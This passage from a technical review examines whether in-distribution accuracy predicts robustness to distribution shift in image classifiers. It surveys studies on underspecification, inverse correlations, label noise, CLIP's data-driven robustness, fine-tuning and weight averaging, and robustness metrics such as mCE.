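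They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten fives from sevens. As they let the classifier use more pixels that were only weakly related to the label, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. For 18 ImageNet networks, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* fits a curve in which the size of a successful attack falls as accuracy rises. According to the fit, a successful attack on a model with 80% accuracy is a fifth to a third as large as one on a model with 60%, depending on the measure of size. The paper suggests that networks become more accurate partly by becoming more sensitive to small differences, such as those between dog breeds, and that this sensitivity also gives an attacker more to exploit.

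The main reply is that an attacker chooses the change to suit the model, while ordinary shifts are not tailored to it. Suppose that each of the 10,000 weak features in the construction moves by the same 0.06, but in a random direction unrelated to the label. The movements almost cancel, so the average shifts by about 0.0006, compared with a signal of 0.03, and accuracy stays at about 99.9%.

Measurements on real data support the reply. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks and tested how well several measures taken on in-distribution data predicted out-of-distribution accuracy. Once they had adjusted for in-distribution accuracy, robustness to attack added almost nothing to the prediction. Robustness to attack can even conflict with robustness to distribution shift. Wang and colleagues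 discuss earlier work in which training against attacks made models rely more on shortcut features, although their own analysis identifies conditions under which it reduces that reliance.

The result of Tsipras and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about robustness to new cameras or new hospitals. Still, the attack succeeds because it moves thousands of weakly predictive features toward the wrong label at once, and an ordinary distribution shift could do the same if those features had a common cause. For example, if they all came from the background of a photograph, swapping the backgrounds of the two classes would reverse them all.

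### Equal accuracy, different robustness

Accuracy can also be a poor guide to robustness when the two do not conflict. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ID test but behave differently elsewhere. These models may differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Their ID scores then give no reason to prefer a model that avoids a shortcut over one that relies on it.

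Image classifiers provide clear examples. Wenzel and colleagues took networks with nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned each on one dataset and tested it on others with the same classes. From 36 datasets they formed 172 pairs of ID and OOD data. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, they found four typical patterns:

- Both accuracies rose together, as when they trained on clip art and tested on sketches.
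- The points formed a vertical line. Models trained on sketches had almost the same ID accuracy, often close to 100%, but very different accuracies on photographs.
- The points formed a horizontal line near zero. No model transferred from infographics to quick drawings, whatever its ID accuracy.
- The points formed a cloud with no clear trend, as when they trained on wildlife photographs from one location and tested on another.

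They say the rising line appeared on only some of the pairs and was not typical. They never saw a falling line.

Wenzel and colleagues argued that the vertical lines don't appear only because the ID test is too easy to separate good models from bad ones. If that were the reason, the same models should perform best under every shift, but the order of the models seemed largely random from one pair to the next. When the line is vertical, an engineer can't find the robust model by measuring ID accuracy more precisely.

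### Why earlier studies might miss inverse correlations

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data sometimes falls as accuracy on data like the training set rises, and that the usual choice of models hides this. They used Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found only a weak trend. They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in random seed and retrained just the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten new seeds each time, which gave 1,000 models.

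The ten starting networks led to similar ID accuracies but different OOD accuracies, another example of underspecification. For nearly every starting network, Teney and colleagues also saw OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose with further training. The range of ID accuracies was narrow, and they sometimes had to enlarge the plot to see the pattern.

To cover a wider range of models, they retrained the last layer with a method designed to produce varied models. It trains 24 copies of the layer at once and penalizes copies that respond to the same features, so each has to solve the task differently. The pattern was much clearer among these models. OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the models that did best on the new hospital's images did not have the highest ID accuracy.

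Teney and colleagues then went back to the 1,000 ordinary models, kept only those trained for ten epochs, and plotted the models from all ten starting networks together. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Teney and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work is that researchers often tune each model for in-distribution (ID) accuracy and discard the other versions before looking at out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which removes the models that could reveal a trade-off. Wenzel and colleagues, for instance, chose four combinations of training length and learning rate that included the best-performing models for each architecture. Another study that Teney and colleagues discuss reported no correlation, positive or negative, but one would have been hard to detect because every method reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy.

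The criticism also affects how to interpret *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which compared ordinary training with specialised methods for unfamiliar data on seven collections of datasets. Ordinary training, done carefully, performed as well as any of the specialised methods. But if researchers select models by ID accuracy, such a comparison can't reveal the advantage of a method that gives up some ID accuracy for robustness. The paper argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for selecting models.

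Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. In one, a small language model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, and the ID and OOD papers came from different periods. Another is Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset in which the association between bird and background is reversed in the test data.

These cases vary in strength as evidence. Waterbirds was deliberately built around a shortcut and is usually scored by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, so an inverse correlation there is unsurprising. In the tumour experiment, the clearest trend comes from models that engineers would not normally train, and the trend among ordinary models is small. The abstracts are more persuasive because the shift comes from the passage of time and the training methods were standard. Together, the cases refute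 the claim that inverse correlations never occur in realistic data, but they don't show how common they are.

### Noisy labels

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal et al., 2024) distinguishes signal features, which determine the right label, from nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. If a picture of a bridge is labelled as a port, the signal features can't explain the label. A network that trains until it makes no errors on the training data has to use nuisance features to memorise the example. This may do little harm on ID data, but if a shift changes the nuisance features, the network's answers change too, even though the signal features have stayed the same.

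The paper proves a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses n nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. (Here τ is a minimum weight, not the weight on the background as before.) Let γ measure how strongly the average shift points against those weights, and let σ measure the random spread of the shift. For inputs that the classifier decides by a small enough margin, the probability that the shift reverses its answer is at least

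1 − exp(−nτ²γ² / (8σ²M²)).

If all the weights are equal in size and γ is half of σ, the bound is about 46% for 20 nuisance features and 96% for 100. Collecting more data with the same rate of wrong labels can reduce robustness, since the model has more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

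The result depends on the direction of the shift. The positive trend returned when the shift in the simulation was nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weights. In the Gaussian setting of Miller and colleagues, a random shift in many dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular. Label noise makes a model vulnerable, but the trend reverses only if the shift also pushes against the features that the model used for memorising.

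Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on satellite images of 30 kinds of site. They made the region of the world correlate with the label in the training data, gave images wrong labels with probability 0.5, and trained more than 400 models of several architectures and widths.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
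| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The models in the last row were stopped early, regularised more strongly (penalised more for complexity) or made narrower. These changes restore the direction of the trend but not its full strength, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of early stopping from that of the other two. In the second row, a shortcut was present and the trend was still positive, so in this dataset the shortcut was not enough to reverse the trend without wrong labels.

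A noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, and the authors created both the noise and the shortcut, so the experiment is best read as demonstrating a mechanism. It does give engineers a specific warning sign, which is a model that fits its training data perfectly when some labels are known to be wrong.

### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show a rising line, even though shortcuts are common, because most of these benchmarks don't test for shortcuts. A shortcut does harm only when its relation to the label changes. If cows stand on grass in both the training and the test photographs, a model that relies on grass will do well on both, even if the photographs differ in other ways. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift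 exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. They call a benchmark without such a shift misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed the line.

The argument is a sound criticism of how researchers use benchmarks, because a high score on a test in which the shortcuts still work is no evidence that a model can do without them. It is weaker as an objection to the first view. When researchers collect images from a new time or place and find a rising line, they learn that shortcuts did no overall damage under that shift, which is what an engineer facing a similar shift wants to know. And if researchers kept only the benchmarks without a line, as the paper recommends for testing resistance to shortcuts, they could not use them to estimate how common the line is.

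In a second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse, a pattern that the overall score can hide. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to find a subset of a given size on which ID and OOD accuracy were as negatively correlated as possible, and measured the correlation on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

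| Task | OOD examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments about different groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects from another dataset (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
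| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full OOD set and −0.60 on the subset. The authors report that models which improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs. A hospital with many such patients could choose the model with the best average performance and get one that does worse on those patients.

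Several checks suggest that the procedure would not find negative correlations in just any data, even though it searches for them. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so the procedure is not simply selecting the hardest cases. The chest X-ray result also held, though at a different strength, when the search used some architecture families and the test used others. Wrong labels in the OOD data could still explain the smallest subsets, because a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often, but they are unlikely to explain a subset that covers three quarters of a dataset.

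The size of the harm is less clear. A correlation of −0.60 means that more accurate models tend to do worse on the subset, but it doesn't show whether they do worse by half a point or by twenty. The subsets are also artificial mixtures that users may never encounter. Salaudeen and colleagues found no inverse subsets for vision-language models used without further training. Correlations there ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, though they warn that both sets may be equally familiar, or equally unfamiliar, to such models. They wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of combining unlike examples, but changed this to "can be" in the published abstract, which fits the evidence better.

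### How rare inverse cases may be

The best reply to the second view is that its most damaging cases may be rare. Wenzel and colleagues found no trend of OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose in any of their 172 pairs, and suggest that trade-offs are uncommon unless someone chooses the test set to produce them. ID accuracy also predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure they took on ID data. When averaged over all tasks, their nine architectures rank in the same order by ID error (10.1% to 14.5%) as by OOD error (36.4% to 44.3%), apart from ties. An engineer who had to choose one architecture for many unknown tasks would do well to choose by ID accuracy.

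An average over many tasks is a poor guide to any single task, and Teney and colleagues could reply that the four pre-selected training settings left little chance of seeing a falling line. They also concede that the frequency of inverse correlations is hard to estimate. Neither study sampled shifts in proportion to how often engineers meet them, so neither can show how common inverse correlations are in practice. Teney and colleagues propose that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. The line rises under mild shifts and is vertical or falling under larger ones, and there is no transfer at all under the most severe. They call this ordering informal, and an engineer would need to know the shift in advance to use it.

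Although falling lines are rare, ID accuracy can still be a poor guide for choosing between models. On a vertical line, the model with the highest ID accuracy is no more likely than the others to be the most robust, and Wenzel and colleagues observed vertical lines without specifically searching for them. In their study, the most reliable way to select a model was to measure accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task. This predicted accuracy on the unseen dataset better than ID accuracy did, but it requires labelled data from at least one source beyond the original.

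## Third view: robustness comes from the training data

The third view is that a model's robustness depends mainly on how varied its training data is. A network trained on sketches, paintings and badly lit photographs should handle all of these, while one trained only on clear photographs may not, even if the two are equally accurate on clear photographs.

The evidence favors a weaker version of this view, in which better training on the same kind of data moves a model along the linear trend between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on shifted data, and broader data can lift it above the trend. The claim that accuracy and robustness go together only because larger and better datasets raise both is too strong, because Miller and colleagues found that the two accuracies moved together even when only the training settings changed.

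### More data, with uneven results

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Of these, 78 were standard models, 86 used a method intended to improve robustness, and 30 were trained on much more data than the ImageNet training set. Many of the robustness methods worked on artificial changes to images, but few helped on natural shifts. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set. The correlation for adversarial changes was −0.05.

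They also warned that a model can be above the trend and still have lower OOD accuracy than the same network without the robustness method. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the method caused, averaged −8.5 points for one common architecture. The training had lowered accuracy on ordinary frames so much that the trend predicted very low OOD accuracy, which the networks exceeded.

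Extra data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, but its effect was small and inconsistent. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. One trained with Google's collection of 300 million images had 1.1, but another trained on the same collection had −0.23.

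The amount of training data alone doesn't seem to explain robustness. When Taori and colleagues cut the number of ImageNet training images by up to a factor of 32, or the number of classes from 1,000 to as few as 125, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. However, they only made ImageNet smaller, so they didn't test the effect of adding images of a different kind.

### What CLIP showed

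The first large gains came from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and a contrastive loss trains them to produce similar lists for an image and its own caption and dissimilar lists for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task.

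CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, half as much as most models trained on ImageNet lose. Across seven natural distribution shifts, zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

Radford and colleagues then fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's features, using the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equate to about three years of progress. Average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, the shift most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions), 3.8 on ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. This is some evidence against the first view, because the image network stayed the same and a large gain in task accuracy brought no average gain in robustness.

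CLIP also did poorly on data unlike its training data. It classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier working from raw pixels. A search of the training data found almost no similar images. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem and instead relies on all data being "effectively in-distribution".

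### Isolating the cause

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which could have made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier studies trained on random subsets of one dataset | None |
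| Captions in training | Train on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with captions or with class labels | None |
| Captions in classification | Try more than 100 ways of wording the class descriptions | No more than from mixing in a random classifier |
| Contrastive loss | Use several contrastive methods on ImageNet images without text | Little or none |
| Source of the images | Replace ImageNet with YFCC, a collection of 15 million varied Flickr images | Large gain |

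The captions for the ImageNet photographs were the original titles, descriptions and tags, recovered by tracing part of the training set back to Flickr. Models trained on these captions followed roughly the same trend as models trained on the labels, and neither group was nearly as robust as the original CLIP.

They also tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing nearly all the language. They pretrained a network on the YFCC images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A full CLIP model trained on YFCC scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. Language was therefore useful mainly because captions let engineers train on varied images without labelling them by hand.

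*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that CLIP models were robust when pretrained on large web collections but not when pretrained on captioned ImageNet photographs. But language may still contribute to robustness. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on controlled mixtures of image styles. Both became more robust as the mixture became broader, but CLIP was consistently more robust than the classifiers.

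### The choice of ID test

All these measurements treat ImageNet accuracy as ID accuracy, but CLIP's training data doesn't come from ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of ID test can change which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models looked more robust when the ID test was ImageNet, but less robust when it was held-out YFCC images.

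A model does relatively badly on an "ID" test drawn from another model's training data, so the trend predicts a low OOD accuracy for it. The model exceeds this prediction without being unusually robust.

Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, one for each training source:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b.

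The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b are fitted to results from many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. The fit is now a plane instead of a line. The correction matters most for LAION, a very large public collection of captioned web images. Across models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, predicting ImageNet-R accuracy from ImageNet accuracy alone gave an R² of 0.216, while using both accuracies gave 0.982.

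| Models | Average effective robustness, ImageNet test only | With both ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| CLIP trained on 15 million LAION images | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP, public CLIP models trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |
| SLIP, CLIP with added image-only training, on YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 |

Some advantages remain, including one of 7.5 points for OpenCLIP on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8. SLIP also keeps part of its lead, though Shi and colleagues caution that its extra training may change the effective training distribution. They conclude that, overall, zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than standard classifiers once ID accuracy is measured properly.

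This undermines the claim that CLIP generalises unusually well from whatever data it receives. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that broad data make a model useful under shift, because the correction doesn't change any model's OOD accuracy. A LAION model still recognises far more artworks than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The two ID accuracies together also reveal a good deal about which data a model was trained on, so controlling for both removes part of the effect that the third view describes. The correction also can't be exact when a developer keeps the training data private, as OpenAI did with CLIP.

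### Whether CLIP had already seen the test

Close matches between training and test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* For each test sketch, they removed every LAION image that resembled it more closely than the most similar ImageNet training image did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, while the trend among ImageNet-trained models predicted about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

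Removing images that resemble particular test sketches still leaves many other sketches in the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that several of the same researchers built to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's most heavily filtered collection, or about 11 million images, were still renditions. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images each.

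| Training images | Average accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

The first two models are almost equally accurate on photographs but differ by more than 18 points on renditions, so an engineer comparing them only on photographs would have had almost no sign of the gap. The model trained only on photographs still kept CLIP's effective robustness on shifts between kinds of photograph. Training on varied photographs therefore helped much more with new photographs than with renditions.

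Kempf and colleagues asked how well training on other styles can substitute for training on sketches. They tested every model on the same sketches and kept the training sets similar in size. A model trained almost entirely on photographs got 19.5% right. Adding clip art, paintings and other non-sketch styles raised this to 30.1%, and also including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. The other styles alone therefore provided about two fifths of the total improvement.

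Adding sketches of only some of the classes that the model had to choose between to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on the other classes, to 28.1%, compared with using no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, assigning any sketch to a class it had already seen sketched. When they used sketches of unrelated objects instead, accuracy rose to 36.9%. The model failed to generalise to very rough "quickdraw" doodles even with the broadest training mixture that had no examples of the tested classes.

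The type of shift also matters. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP is generally no more robust than standard models outside natural shifts. Predicting robustness therefore requires knowing how the training data relate to the shift, not just that they are diverse.

### How fine-tuning can lose robustness

If broad pretraining makes a model robust, fine-tuning on a narrower dataset may undo some of the benefit. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of a pretrained image network, which changes all the weights, with linear probing, which changes only the last layer. That layer turns the network's internal features into an answer.

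| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy, ten shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was 2.2 points more accurate than linear probing on in-distribution data but 6.9 points less accurate on out-of-distribution data. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen by out-of-distribution accuracy, fine-tuning reached 61.3% on that data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

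Kumar and colleagues attribute this to feature distortion. A small example based on their theory shows how it works. Suppose each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has already produced the feature x₁ + x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 2. But in the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0.

Linear probing finds the multiplier 2 and gets every input right. Full fine-tuning adjusts the multiplier and the feature together. Starting from a multiplier of 0 and using very small training steps, it ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. The output is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on the fine-tuning data but wrong whenever x₂ is not 0. The feature's weight on x₂ never changes, because x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example, but its weight on x₁ grows, so the multiplier ends up too small for x₂.

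This is why the remedy in the last row of the table is to train the last layer first. Full fine-tuning then has little error left to correct, so the features move less. On one dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that the features moved about a twentieth as far as with ordinary fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning had higher OOD accuracy than linear probing on the two rebuilt test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, where the shift is small. It also did better when the pretrained features were poor. It does worse when the pretrained features are good and the new data differ substantially from the fine-tuning data.

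Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a way to recover the loss after fine-tuning. They averaged each weight in the original model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight in the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

With α = 0.5, the two models have equal influence. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces useless answers, but here the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stays high on the path between them.

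| CLIP model | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy, five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model is the best on both measures, so someone choosing among these four by ImageNet accuracy would correctly pick it. Without it, they would pick the fully fine-tuned model, which is the worst of the other three under shift. Part of the method's advantage also remains after the correction by Shi and colleagues. For models pretrained on LAION, the method's average effective robustness fell from 8.3 points to 4.7, though Shi and colleagues were unsure how to define the training distribution of an averaged model.

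Wortsman and colleagues found that two fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate, the size of each weight update, were 0.3 points apart in accuracy on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under shift. Increasing the learning rate from a very small value to a moderate one raised accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 8 under shift. This sensitivity to training settings is their most worrying result for anyone selecting a model by accuracy. It shows that tuning for task accuracy can lower robustness even when the pretraining data stay the same. The comparisons are between separate runs, so they don't settle how checkpoints within one run behave.

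### What the view predicts for language models

Language models are pretrained on very broad text, so they resemble CLIP more than the older ImageNet classifiers. If the third view also holds for language models, they should be most robust to shifts that their pretraining text covers, such as product reviews or common misspellings, and less robust to formats that are rare in that text. Two models with equal accuracy on a task could then differ widely in robustness because they were pretrained on different text.

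All checkpoints of one fine-tuning run share the same pretraining, so the breadth of the pretraining data can't explain why some are more robust than others. On this view, the differences should depend on how much useful pretrained behaviour each checkpoint has kept and how much it has learned about the task. Task accuracy reflects what a checkpoint has learned about the task, but it may not drop when the checkpoint loses pretrained behaviour. The most accurate checkpoint could be less robust than an earlier one, especially if the shifted data resemble the pretraining text more than the fine-tuning examples.

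These predictions come from image models. Wortsman and colleagues expected their findings to extend to language but tested only image classification. Radford and colleagues wondered whether their results would hold for GPT models, and the evidence they cited was mixed. One earlier study found that pretraining improved robustness in sentiment analysis, but another found little sign of effective robustness in question answering.

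## Does the answer depend on how robustness is measured?

The three views differ partly because their supporters measure robustness differently, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about real networks.

### Two scores for the same networks

Hendrycks and Dietterich used ImageNet-C, their set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, to show how far two measures of robustness can diverge. It includes 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, each at five severities. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions because it is meant to test how networks handle corruptions they haven't seen before.

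Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet. For a given corruption, let E(s) be the network's error rate at severity s, and let A(s) be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE = [E(1) + … + E(5)] / [A(1) + … + A(5)].

Its average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). The second score first subtracts each network's error on clean images, E(0) or A(0):

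relative CE = [E(1) + … + E(5) − 5E(0)] / [A(1) + … + A(5) − 5A(0)].

Despite its name, the relative score compares drops in percentage points. The table also gives the flip rate, which comes from a companion set of image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame. Lower is better in every column, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition in the last three columns.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
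|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE by 23%, but relative mCE rose by 5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE, and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed".

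That conclusion applies only to the first three rows. The other networks, which combine features from more parts of the network, improved on both scores. Choosing by accuracy would also favor ResNet-50 over DenseNet-121, which makes more errors on clean images but does better in all three other columns.

The relative score also favours weak networks, because they have less accuracy to lose. A network that guessed at random would show no drop. AlexNet gets 56.5% of clean images right and only 7.7% of those with impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels), so its accuracy could hardly fall much further.

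Multiplying the published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives each network's average accuracy on the corrupted images, and from that the other measures.

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 21% | 39% | ResNet-50 |
| Drop from clean accuracy | 35 points | 37 points | AlexNet, narrowly |
| Corrupted accuracy ÷ clean accuracy | 0.37 | 0.51 | ResNet-50 |

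A single linear trend can lead to all of these conclusions. On the probit scale, AlexNet's accuracy falls by about 0.97 and ResNet-50's by about 0.99. Suppose every network's accuracy fell by exactly 0.98. All of the networks would then lie on one line and have an effective robustness of zero.

| Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23.4% | 36.6 points | 0.39 |
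| 70% | 32.4% | 37.6 points | 0.46 |
| 80% | 44.5% | 35.5 points | 0.56 |
| 90% | 61.9% | 28.1 points | 0.69 |

Along this line, as clean accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, corrupted accuracy nearly doubles, the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy hardly changes, and the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy rises by more than 40%. A researcher who measures corrupted accuracy could therefore report a large gain in robustness, while one who measures the drop could report no gain from the same predictions. Real networks follow such a line only loosely, and VGG-19's corrupted accuracy is about five points below this one.

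### Three kinds of robustness in 326 models

The ratio therefore doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. This affects how to interpret the largest comparison of this kind, in which Hesse and colleagues scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. These include accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its chance of being right), reliance on backgrounds, and number of parameters. All three robustness scores are ratios to clean accuracy, and the one for unfamiliar images uses sketches, silhouettes and other renditions.

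They compared the qualities by rank correlation, which is positive when two measures tend to put models in the same order. Accuracy had a statistically significant positive correlation with both OOD robustness and adversarial robustness. Most of the qualities improved together; the exceptions were calibration and the number of parameters. This supports the first view only weakly, because models on a single line can show a positive correlation between accuracy and the ratio even if none has effective robustness. More training data also improved most of the qualities, so it could account for part of the correlation.

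Individual models show how much accuracy leaves unexplained.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corruption ratio | OOD ratio | Adversarial ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76% | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81% | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| DINOv2-B | 85% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| EVA-02-B | 88% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

ResNet-50 and CLIP have the same clean accuracy, so no adjustment for accuracy can explain the gap between them. CLIP's training images did not come from ImageNet, however, which complicates the comparison for the reasons Shi and colleagues gave. Among the other three models, the corruption and OOD ratios rise with accuracy, but the adversarial ratio doesn't rise steadily.

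The different kinds of robustness are also not consistently correlated. Across all 326 models, adversarial robustness had no significant correlation with corruption robustness (p = 0.84) or OOD robustness (p = 0.15). When Hesse and colleagues used a smaller set of models, similar to the set in an earlier study, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.69. The correlations were negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers. Studies that use the same measures can therefore reach different answers if they test different models.

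One experiment shows more directly that different kinds of robustness can change in opposite directions. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 ordinary networks with versions trained with a newer recipe, which makes up to 600 passes through the data. Accuracy hardly changed. The adversarial ratio rose from 0.12 to 0.47, while corruption and out-of-distribution robustness fell.

Even the measured gain in adversarial robustness depends on the attack. The main tests used two simple attacks that change each pixel in whichever direction increases the network's error. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, the same networks improved only from 0.03 to 0.05, whereas networks trained specifically to resist attacks reached 0.68. Hesse and colleagues prefer the simpler attacks because AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinary models to below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to compare.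 The simpler attacks are therefore reasonable for ranking ordinary models, but AutoAttack is the better test for an engineer who expects a determined attacker.

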